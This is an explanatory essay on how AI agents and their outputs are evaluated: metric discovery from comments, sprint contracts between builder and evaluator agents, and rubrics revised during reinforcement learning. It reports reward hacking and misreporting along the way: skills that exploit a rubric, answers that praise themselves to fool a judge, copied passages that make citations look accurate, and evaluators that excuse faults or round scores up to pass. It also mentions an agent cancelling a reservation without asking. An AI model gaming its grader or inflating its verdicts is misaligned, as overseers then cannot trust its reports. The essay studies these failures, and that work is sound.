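Redundancy has nearly the opposite problem, because it counts a correct judgement as waste if nobody mentioned it. In the paper's example from WebVoyager, three quarters of the judgements were redundant. Most redundant judgements on that benchmark were probably true, because all 40 of the judge model's results there were fully correct in the human check. Many would be trivial, like the one about the correct buttons, but some may be faults that the commenter overlooked.

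The redundancy penalty is mild because it only decides between sets of metrics with almost the same coverage, but it can still remove a useful metric. Suppose the library's agent manages members' loans, and people make 150 remarks about 100 of its runs. One person notices that the agent cancelled a reservation without asking. AutoLibra compares two sets of metrics, and only the second has a metric for this fault. Each covered remark matches a different judgement.

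| | Without the metric | With the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks covered | 129 of 150 (86.0%) | 130 of 150 (86.7%) |
| Judgements made | 400 | 410 |
| Judgements no remark matches | 271 (67.8%) | 280 (68.3%) |

The new metric applies to ten runs, and the judge model flags the agent in all ten for cancelling a reservation without asking. One of these judgements matches the remark. The other nine are faults that people missed, and they count against the metric. The two sets of metrics are within one point of each other in coverage, so AutoLibra chooses the one with lower redundancy and drops the new metric. If three of the cancellations had each drawn a complaint, coverage would have been two points higher and AutoLibra would have kept the metric.

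The simplest remedy is to show people the unmatched judgements and ask whether they agree. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a similar approach to fact-checking. Experts were unreliable when labelling claims on their own, but much more reliable when they audited disputed claims and could compare two concrete cases. Over four rounds of auditing, accuracy on a hidden test set rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Similarly, an expert shown "the agent cancelled a reservation without asking" only has to check that part of the run, rather than notice the fault unprompted.

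If people confirm such a judgement, the evaluator can stop counting it as redundant, but shouldn't simply add it to the remarks used to calculate coverage. The metrics already detect that fault, so every confirmed judgement would raise coverage without showing that the metrics match anything people had noticed for themselves.

### Auditing metrics on examples the search never sees

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, start from a small set of reference examples instead of comments. They build a metric from many small detectors, each of which checks an output for one kind of drawback. An automatic search adds, revises and removes detectors to find a combination that agrees with ten reference items. Agreement on unlabelled outputs also constrains the search. They then audit the result on a separate set of reference items that the search never reads.

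The metric guides an agent that writes and revises its own skills, which are reusable instructions for doing tasks. The study compares how much the agent improves on held-out tasks when guided by the evolved metric with how much it improves when guided by the correct answers or, for reports, by the best available rubric. On programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88 to 110% as much improvement. If correct answers would have raised the agent's success rate by 20 points, for instance, the evolved metric would have raised it by about 18 to 22.

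This is an impressive result for ten reference items, but ten is a very small sample for discovering faults. If 5% of outputs have a certain fault, ten randomly chosen items have about a 60% chance of including no example of it. The search would then have no labelled example to justify keeping a detector for that fault, and a separate set of similar size would often lack one too. A fault that affects 20% of outputs would be absent from ten items only about 11% of the time.

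The reference items were still essential. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on them, the metric collapsed into an empty detector that didn't usefully measure quality. The audit caught a different problem in report writing, where an independent judge model detected that the agent's skills had learned to exploit the rubric. Adding one detector fixed this. Another judge model, which had been told what the task was, preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. That supports the repair, although it is still a model's opinion of what a good report is.

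*Who Grades the Grader?* has a check that AutoLibra lacks, since an independent judge can object to something that neither the metric nor the reference items cover. AutoLibra's advantage is that it uses people's comments on runs they have read, without asking them to label outputs as right or wrong. The two methods could be combined by using comments to suggest the detectors and having a separate group of people supply the items for the audit.

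Neither method's gains prove that its metrics are right. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, discusses *Who Grades the Grader?* and warns that gains don't necessarily show that an evolved metric is valid. An agent can improve because a metric rewards something that usually accompanies good work, such as checking the output before submitting it, even if the metric doesn't measure much of what users want.

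Other recent work also tests changes on examples that played no part in proposing them. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics that judge how well an agent uses written skills. One model proposes a change after seeing some of the agent's runs. It can't see the validation runs, approve its own proposal or delete a critical step from the rubric. The system accepts the change only if the revised rubric does better on the validation runs without damaging essential checks. *DecoEvo* (2026) revises the instructions that generate rubrics, and accepts a revision only if it improves at least one objective on held-out cases without making any other materially worse.

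*SkillCoach* also compares the rubrics with human references. The revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points in those references, up from 71.6% for the original ones. The figure isn't comparable with AutoLibra's 88%, because it counts points that people considered important for the task, while AutoLibra's counts remarks about what an agent did. The comparison with human references is useful because the validation runs help to choose the rubric. After many proposals, a rubric can come to suit those particular runs, which only a reference that never influenced the choice can show.

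An evaluator can also test for a blind spot by planting a fault. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) took one project that had scored well and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. Each model in the study then graded every faulty copy. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, lowered the score substantially. The test showed that the graders were missing the other six without requiring any collected comments, but somebody had to think of those faults first.

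## Two AI agents that agree on what "done" means before building

AutoLibra derives its metrics from work that people have already seen. Criteria can also be set before the work starts, even for a program that nobody has specified in detail, if the agent that will build it and the agent that will judge it agree on them. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system that works this way. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and instructions and determines what happens next.

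The system has three agents, all running the same Claude model. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious but to leave out technical details, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. A generator then writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would.

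Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator negotiate a "sprint contract", which defines a small task and its acceptance criteria. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, explain that the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.

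Besides checking the agreed criteria, the evaluator reports any other bugs it finds and scores each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a set minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed comments on what went wrong.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran's first example was a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make simple video games. It had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for the characters, and a mode for playing the result. The planner turned this into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator's findings were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation:

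| Criterion in a contract | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills the area with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended |
| The user can select and delete a character's starting point | Clicking the point selected it only partly, so the Delete key had no effect |
| Other software can change the order of animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

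The third fault had passed the program's unit tests, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

For comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent running the same model. It took 20 minutes and cost $9, whereas the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls, because the code connecting them to the game was broken. In the three agents' version, the character moved and the game worked, but the character sank into a platform after landing on it, and one wall was too high to jump.

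The original request included a playable test mode, so anyone who pressed an arrow key could see that the single agent had failed, without discovering a hidden requirement. In this example, the evaluator may have helped mainly by using the program.

The planner also added features nobody had requested, including music, an AI assistant for designing levels, and links for sharing games. Like the library's Polish text, these changed the task. Rajasekaran had asked for ambition and AI features, so the additions were welcome here, but a client paying $200 might have preferred to choose which ones to include. The contracts offered little protection against such additions, because the generator and evaluator both started from the planner's specification.

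### The music program

When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and the contracts with them. The generator now built the whole program in one go, and the evaluator checked it afterwards. The next example, a music production program that runs in a browser, was therefore made without contracts. It took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| | Time | Cost |
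|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Three checks by the evaluator | 25 min | $10.39 |
| Two further rounds of building | 1 h 13 min | $42.77 |

In its first check, the evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for show. Users couldn't move clips of sound along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels, though the specification required both. In its second check, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users still couldn't split a clip. A screenshot would have revealed few of these faults, and finding them accounted for only a twelfth of the total cost.

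But Claude could not hear the music. Prabaker and Wilson report that people found the program well developed but the music poor. The evaluator could confirm that a melody was there by operating the controls, but not that it was worth listening to, so more rounds of the same checks would not have helped.

The sprints, the contracts and the check after each sprint were all removed at once, while the model and the task also changed, so dropping the contracts doesn't show that they were useless. Rajasekaran removed the sprints because Opus 4.6 could keep a long build coherent without having its work divided up, which is little evidence about whether agreed criteria help. The planner stayed because without it the generator built a program with fewer features. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Anthropic has released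 several stronger models since, so that boundary has probably moved again.

### From "is this design good?" to four criteria

Before using the evaluator on whole programs, Rajasekaran had developed it on the design of web pages, where no test can determine whether a result is good. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard for a model to answer consistently. It can more easily judge whether a page follows stated principles, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria:

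- **Design quality:** the colours, lettering, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices. It fails if it relies on unmodified templates or on typical AI habits, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- **Functionality:** visitors can understand the page and do what they came to do.

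Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the other two criteria counted for more. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, to align its judgment with the author's taste and reduce drift between rounds. The resulting score measures how well a page suits one person's preferences, with extra weight on the criteria where Claude was weaker. That is reasonable for a design brief, but another team would need its own examples and weights.

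The generator and evaluator then went through 5 to 15 rounds of revision and criticism for each page. On a site for a Dutch art museum, nine rounds produced a polished but unsurprising dark page. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Rajasekaran had never seen a single attempt produce such a leap. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so the evaluator's scores still didn't match Rajasekaran's preferences.

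The generator could read the criteria too, and even its first pages, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The criteria were working as instructions. When Rajasekaran wrote in them that the best designs are "museum quality", the pages began to converge on one look, because the generator also treated a phrase meant to set a high standard as a description of what kind of page to make. Each page could look original on its own, so an evaluator that scores one page at a time would probably miss the convergence, and someone has to compare several pages side by side to see it.

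*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 problems in building web interfaces, sets 11 to 52 criteria for each problem before any agent starts. Core tasks pass or fail on those criteria. The benchmark also compares the subjective quality of the presentation with a reference version. This comparison affects the graded score but not acceptance, so a plain page that works can still be accepted.

### Evaluators that excuse faults

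Rajasekaran separated the two roles because Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. But in early runs, the separate evaluator still found real faults, decided they weren't a big deal, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions accordingly. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

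Prabaker and Wilson also recommend reading the full record of a run, because an agent's summary can leave out whatever made a wrong action seem sensible. They found it better to hide the generator's reasoning from the evaluator, since that reasoning could pass on the generator's mistaken confidence.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports similar leniency in an AI auditor. The auditor correctly marked a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. For 17 of 23 research packages, it rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The paper suggests having models only list findings and using a fixed rule to turn the list into a verdict. Rajasekaran's minimum scores only partly achieve this, because the evaluator still chooses the scores.

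*OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Accepting an unfinished task as done was the most common error for every judge and made up about two thirds of their errors overall. The fault with the music program's recording button is the kind that such a judge would let through. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes code that a judge model rated 4 out of 5 and a person rated 2. It points out that leniency is worse than random error when a system is optimising for the judge's approval. Random errors tend to cancel out, but the system can exploit a consistent bias.

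Telling an evaluator to be strict may only replace one kind of error with another. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to review equal numbers of correct and incorrect pieces of code. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lenient ones accepted 77 to 95% of the incorrect code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. Rajasekaran's evaluator may well do better, because it uses the running program and has a detailed checklist. But Rajasekaran doesn't report how often it wrongly approves or rejects work, so we can't tell how much better.

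A long run might also make an evaluator more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three fairly small models check solutions to mathematics problems. When a model's context contained an earlier check and repair of another solution, it reported errors in correct solutions less often, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The model had become less likely to report errors, with no detectable improvement in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The change was useful because these models raised too many false alarms, but it would be harmful in an evaluator that is already too lenient. Starting each check in a fresh context is a simple precaution.

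### Will the worker make the criteria easy?

The generator drafts the tests it will later have to pass. If the library let a designer do the same, the designer might propose "the leaflet explains how to borrow an e-book", which almost any leaflet would pass. A more useful test would be "a member who has never used the app can borrow a book in five minutes with only the leaflet".

A model could learn to do this on purpose. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model partly on how well its answers meet a rubric it wrote itself, warns that the model could earn more reward by writing a few trivial criteria, so the training also rewards answers that meet a separate reference rubric. A generator that only follows a prompt, as Rajasekaran's seems to have done, isn't trained on such a reward.

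Honest oversights seem the more likely problem. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds programs from source code. It passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to add.

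Thorough criteria don't fully solve this. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave coding agents a series of stages with explicit acceptance criteria. When an agent's own final tests passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the earlier code was sound and the agent had tested every criterion and passed its own tests. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. An agent that misunderstands a criterion can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding.

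The evaluator's review offers some protection, since it can reject a vague criterion like the designer's first one. The system also regularly shows both agents the planner's specification, so they can see when a contract omits part of a feature. Because they agree on the criteria before any code exists, they can't fit them to the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that a model tends to tailor a rubric to what the agent did if it writes and applies the rubric in a single step, and recommends writing the criteria from the task alone.

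But the evaluator runs the same model as the generator, so they may misread the specification in the same way or both overlook a requirement like the git program's repository boundary. An evaluator that excuses faults in a program may also approve a faulty contract. Rajasekaran doesn't say how many criteria the evaluator added, tightened or rejected. The level editor's contract was detailed, with 27 criteria, but that number doesn't show how demanding they were.

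Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, tried sprint contracts on five tasks. The evaluator approved three plans in the first round and improved a fourth by noticing a missing step. On the fifth, the agents still disagreed after three rounds, so the system adopted the generator's latest plan. The paper says that 80% of plans passed in the first round, but its table shows three out of five, or 60%.

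Wang and colleagues' system accepts any plan that the evaluator scores at 0.8 or more, even if the evaluator also marks it "not approved", which happened often. They found the scores more reliable than the yes-or-no answers. Still, both this rule and the three-round limit settle disagreements in the worker's favour. They also didn't run the tasks without contracts, so we can't tell from their results whether the contracts improved the work.

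### Controlled tests of similar systems

Rajasekaran's account is useful because it describes failures as well as successes, but it is weak evidence for contracts. It compares one game maker built by three agents with one built by a single agent on less than a twentieth of the budget. The same person designed the system, tuned the evaluator to their own judgment and assessed the results.

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, ran a fairer comparison. Their system also has a planner, a developer and an independent tester, whose report goes back to the planner for the next round. They compared it with the same agent simply told to continue, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 45 games from GameCraft-Bench, which scores games from 0 to 100:

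| Development passes | Agent told to continue | Planner, developer and tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because two passes of the full system scored higher than three passes of the plain agent while using fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

The ten-point lead in the first row can't come from the tester's findings, because the tester doesn't examine the game until the first pass is finished. It must come from the plan and from the developer's instructions, which include testing each change along the way. The tester's evidence mattered later. When the planner had to work without it, the score after three passes fell from 71.5 to 65.2. These results support Rajasekaran's decision to keep both a planner and an evaluator, but they don't test negotiation, because the planner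 and tester set the requirements without the developer.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested how much an independent evaluator adds. They planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests written by the agent that built the program caught 85% of them on average, while tests written by a fresh copy of the same model caught 95%. The builder had often implemented a subtle rule correctly but not tested it. Tests written by another company's model caught only 85%, though that model may simply have been less capable.

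The second copy first wrote tests from the specification, without seeing the code. At this stage, it questioned two points that Sion and April had deliberately left ambiguous, neither of which the builder raised. This is good evidence for discussing criteria before looking at the result.

The study also gives a reason to let the builder object. An error in Sion and April's own software made many valid tests fail on every program, including correct ones. When one builder received these failures, it correctly explained that the tests were being run wrongly and left its code unchanged. But Sion and April don't want the builder to decide what counts as success. They propose, but did not test, having a person approve a list of what the builder must demonstrate. The person would approve it before building starts, so that the builder can't change it afterwards.

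*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared agents that had a written contract with agents that had an ordinary request. All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the tasks were too easy to show whether contracts make code more correct. The contracts did make the code easier to review. Reviewers who didn't know which agents had a contract favoured the contract version in 62 of 90 paired scores and never favoured the other. With a contract, agents explained their changes, described how to verify them and stated their limitations.

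Detailed criteria also make it easier to repair a fault. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents projects of 20 successive requests. When they told the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, the share of projects completed rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, they also repeated the bare message, which took about three rounds to help as much as naming the failed tests once. The 27 criteria for the level editor could help in this way whichever agent wrote them.

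None of these studies compares negotiated criteria with criteria that the evaluator writes alone from the same specification. A direct test would give each set of criteria to the same generator and score the results with tests that neither agent had seen. Without that evidence, the cautious choice is to let the generator point out ambiguous or impossible criteria, but not to require its agreement before keeping them.

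## Training a model on criteria that change as it learns

A vague criterion in a sprint contract can spoil one program, but training a model on a vague criterion does more damage because the habits that satisfied it persist in the model's later answers. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore tried revising the criteria during training.

### Rewards from a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. For open-ended work, developers can instead have the model write several answers to the same prompt and use a judge model to score each one against a rubric.

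A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others in its group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, and $A_j$ is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes four leaflets for the library, with rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four rewards were 8, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

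### How a model outgrows its rubric

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which a model trained on rubrics began to praise its own answers. It added sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge model often scored the answers as if these claims were true.

A rubric can also miss differences between answers when no one is gaming it. In another of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the white substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, so the scores don't train the model to prefer either one.

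Rubrics tend to list what an answer should contain more than what it should leave out, which favours long answers. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on fixed human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests with reference answers. The model's win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training and 28.0% afterwards, so nearly all the apparent improvement on this test was associated with longer answers.

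Even a sound criterion stops teaching the model anything once every answer meets it, because equal credit doesn't affect the advantages.

### Finding criteria by comparing two answers

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria at every training step:

1. The current model and a control model each write answers to the same prompt. The control is either the model as it was before training or its version from the previous step.
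2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each with one answer from either model. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. o3-mini merges criteria that overlap, which usually leaves about eight.
4. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current model's answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the model with these scores. The next time the prompt comes up, the search starts again from the original rubric.

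Comparing pairs of answers suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between answers, but it can't reveal a fault that both answers share. If the model gradually starts praising its own answers, its version from the previous step will do so almost as much, so the untrained model should be a better comparison for catching the habit.

The instructions forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge, so every new criterion must be based on something in one of the answers. This can turn an incidental feature, such as leaflet B's diagram, or even an error into a requirement. Rezaei and colleagues describe the remark that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable quality that the rubric failed to reward. The remark is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

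The new criteria can also carry a lot of weight. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human-written rubric has positive weights totalling 51. The comparison with the untrained model added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43, almost half of the new denominator. Some of these repeat the original rubric's criteria on hazards, alternative routes and correct chemical names. The merging step compares the new criteria only with each other, so it wouldn't catch these repeats.

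### What OnlineRubrics gained

The table compares training on fixed human-written rubrics with training on the same rubrics plus new criteria. In the third column, o3-mini derived the new criteria from single answers. In the last column, it derived them from pairs of answers, with the previous step's model as the control.

| | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Added from single answers | Added from pairs |
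|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general questions | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Rubric score, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| The same, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

The most striking gain, from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length. On the rubric scores, pairs are barely better than single answers, so most of the gain there comes from adding criteria at all. But the criteria have to suit the prompt, since adding the same general requirements to every rubric lowered the score on general questions to 59.4.

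GPT-4.1-mini produced both the training rewards and the final rubric scores, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. Its answers also improved when judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training. On the expert questions, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than the untrained model's 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% when training used fixed rubrics.

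Zhang and colleagues later trained three other models with OnlineRubrics to compare it with their own method, CoCA. Averaged over seven medical, scientific and psychological benchmarks, OnlineRubrics beat training on fixed rubrics by 0.1, 1.4 and 1.3 points. Researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own, but these gains suggest that the benefit is real and usually small.

### A bound on the error from missing criteria

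Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the true value of an answer $o$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum over a complete set of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them:

$$U(x,o) = w_E^{\top} f_E(x,o) + w_I^{\top} f_I(x,o)$$

The vector $f_E$ has a 1 for each criterion in the rubric that the answer meets and a 0 for each one it doesn't. The vector $f_I$ does the same for the missing criteria, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ hold the weights. The rubric's reward is only the first term. Let $g_U$ be the gradient (the change that training makes to the model's parameters) under the true value, and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric. Then

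$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) \rVert^2\right]} \; \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring minus signs. The square root measures how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. It doesn't depend on the rubric, so adding criteria that halve the missing weight also halves the largest possible error.

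The proof starts from the missing part of the value, $Y = w_I^{\top} f_I$. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so only the variation in $Y$ matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error by the square root above times the standard deviation of $Y$. The last two steps of the printed proof set this standard deviation equal to the root mean square of $Y$, and the root mean square equal to the total missing weight. Both equals signs should be "less than or equal to". The second equality would hold only if every answer met every missing criterion, but then $Y$ would be the same for all answers and the error would be zero. The proposition still holds after the correction, because it gives only an upper bound.

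The proof depends on strong assumptions. The value of an answer must be a simple sum of yes-or-no criteria, the criteria and weights in the rubric must be correct, and the judge must make no mistakes. The proof also uses raw rewards and a plain gradient, whereas GRPO standardises rewards and limits the size of each update.

Reducing the bound on the possible error doesn't guarantee a lower error, either. Suppose the leaflet rubric lacks two equally important criteria, "covers every device" and "fits on one page", and every leaflet the model writes meets exactly one of them. Together they would add the same amount to each score, so omitting both does no harm. Adding only "covers every device" halves the missing weight, but training then pushes the model towards long leaflets. A new criterion that doesn't belong in the true set, like one that rewards the claim about limewater, adds its weight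 to the possible error.

### Why a growing denominator does less harm in training

When the library's list grew from ten criteria to fifteen, scores from before and after were no longer comparable. GRPO avoids most of this problem because it scores all the answers in a group on the same list. If $N_j$ is the number of points that answer $j$ earns and $D$ is the shared denominator, then

$$\frac{N_j/D - \text{mean}(N)/D}{\text{std}(N)/D} = \frac{N_j - \text{mean}(N)}{\text{std}(N)}$$

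The number of criteria in the rubric cancels out when advantages are calculated. If the rubric for the four leaflets gains five criteria that none of them meets, their scores fall from 80, 60, 60 and 40% to 53, 40, 40 and 27%, but their advantages are still 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. New criteria affect training only if the answers differ on them.

Changes in the criteria still affect the average reward over a whole training run. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the criteria get harder, the model may still be improving. The rubric score's denominator also stops cancelling when developers add a separate reward, such as one for correct citations. A longer rubric then shrinks the differences in rubric score while the citation reward stays the same size, so citations count for more.

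Standardising also has a drawback: if the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, that criterion's weight cancels along with the denominator. A criterion about tidy headings with a weight of 1 then affects the group's advantages as much as one about patient safety with a weight of 10. This matters late in training, when answers meet most of the original criteria and many of the remaining differences are minor.

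### Criteria from searches

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. A model that writes criteria from memory may lack information about what a good report should contain. The researchers therefore ran a search for each question and gave the results to the model that wrote the starting criteria. Of these criteria, 56% named something specific, such as a benchmark that the report should mention, compared with 22% of those written without a search. The starting criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

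At each step, GPT-4.1 reads a group of reports and what the model being trained found while researching them. It can then add positive criteria, which reward strengths or useful facts that only some of the reports contain, and negative criteria, which penalise bad habits such as copying passages word for word so that the citations look accurate. After scoring, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary, and keeps only the top few.

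Changing the criteria during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with training on the starting criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the changing criteria probably account for only a small part of that gain.

A small experiment shows how the method can correct an unexpected habit. Shao and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on a single request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The only starting criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey paper, including a program for analysing responses to a questionnaire, another kind of survey. In one run, GPT-4.1 could add criteria,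 and it penalised irrelevant code. Such answers became rarer than in a second run, where the criterion stayed fixed.

The experiment used one question, a deliberately inadequate rubric, and a measure of success that matched the new penalty, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that the surveys got better.

### What a retired criterion was guarding

Once no answer contains code, the penalty for code no longer distinguishes between answers, so the system deletes it. The deletion doesn't affect training at that step, because the criterion had no effect on the advantages. But if later answers contain code, the system won't penalise it until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

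A group of answers is also a small sample. If one answer in ten fails a criterion, all eight answers in a group will still meet it 43% of the time. DR Tulu's rule deletes added criteria that every answer meets and also those that every answer fails, even though a requirement the model can't meet yet may be the most important one on the list.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves unmet requirements in place, while CoCA rewrites them as easier intermediate goals and tightens those that every answer meets, without changing their weights. RARE replaces only criteria on which all eight answers get full marks, and at most three at a time. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the old criterion, so the total possible score never changes.

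Tian and colleagues trained models to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts contained everything requested, so the criterion for this no longer distinguished between them. A new criterion, whether the plot made sense, replaced it. One script got full marks for explaining its earlier clues. Another got no marks because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

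They also checked whether new scripts still met the criteria that RARE had replaced:

| | When replaced | After one pass through the data | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that met all the replaced criteria | 100% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Groups of eight in which every script did | 100% | 56.0% | 66.3% |

The first column is 100% by design, so some decline was likely even if the model hadn't changed. Without a comparison run that kept the old criteria, we can't tell how much of the decline came from dropping them. But in a third of the groups at the end of training, at least one script failed an old criterion, so that criterion could have provided a training signal again. A simple safeguard would be to rescore the retired criteria periodically and restore any that answers now fail.

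### Replacing criteria, or training a model to write them

RARE's scripts averaged 75.8 out of 100 on twelve fixed measures of quality when each replacement criterion targeted a flaw that had appeared in the scripts. The average was 74.0 when replacements rewarded a desirable quality instead, and 72.0 for training on fixed rubrics. A flaw can usually be fixed in several ways, so penalising it leaves the model more freedom than rewarding one particular strength.

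GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. But human reviewers also preferred RARE's scripts. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13.

Tian and colleagues also adapted DR Tulu's method to script writing, where it scored 70.4, lower than the fixed rubrics did. Their version had no searches, one of the original method's main strengths, but the result still shows that changing the criteria can do harm.

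Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train a single model to write both the answers and the criteria. It earns rewards for criteria that separate the current answers and for sets of criteria that rank the answers much as its other sets do. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are false, redundant or unsupported by the request. On five benchmarks, the average scores over three training runs were:

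| | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Changing criteria, from a separate untrained writer | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Changing criteria, from the model in training | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Changing the criteria during training made almost no difference when an untrained model of the same size wrote them. Criteria from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, did help, raising the smaller model's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 39.5 to 42.3. EvoRubric reached 45.1.

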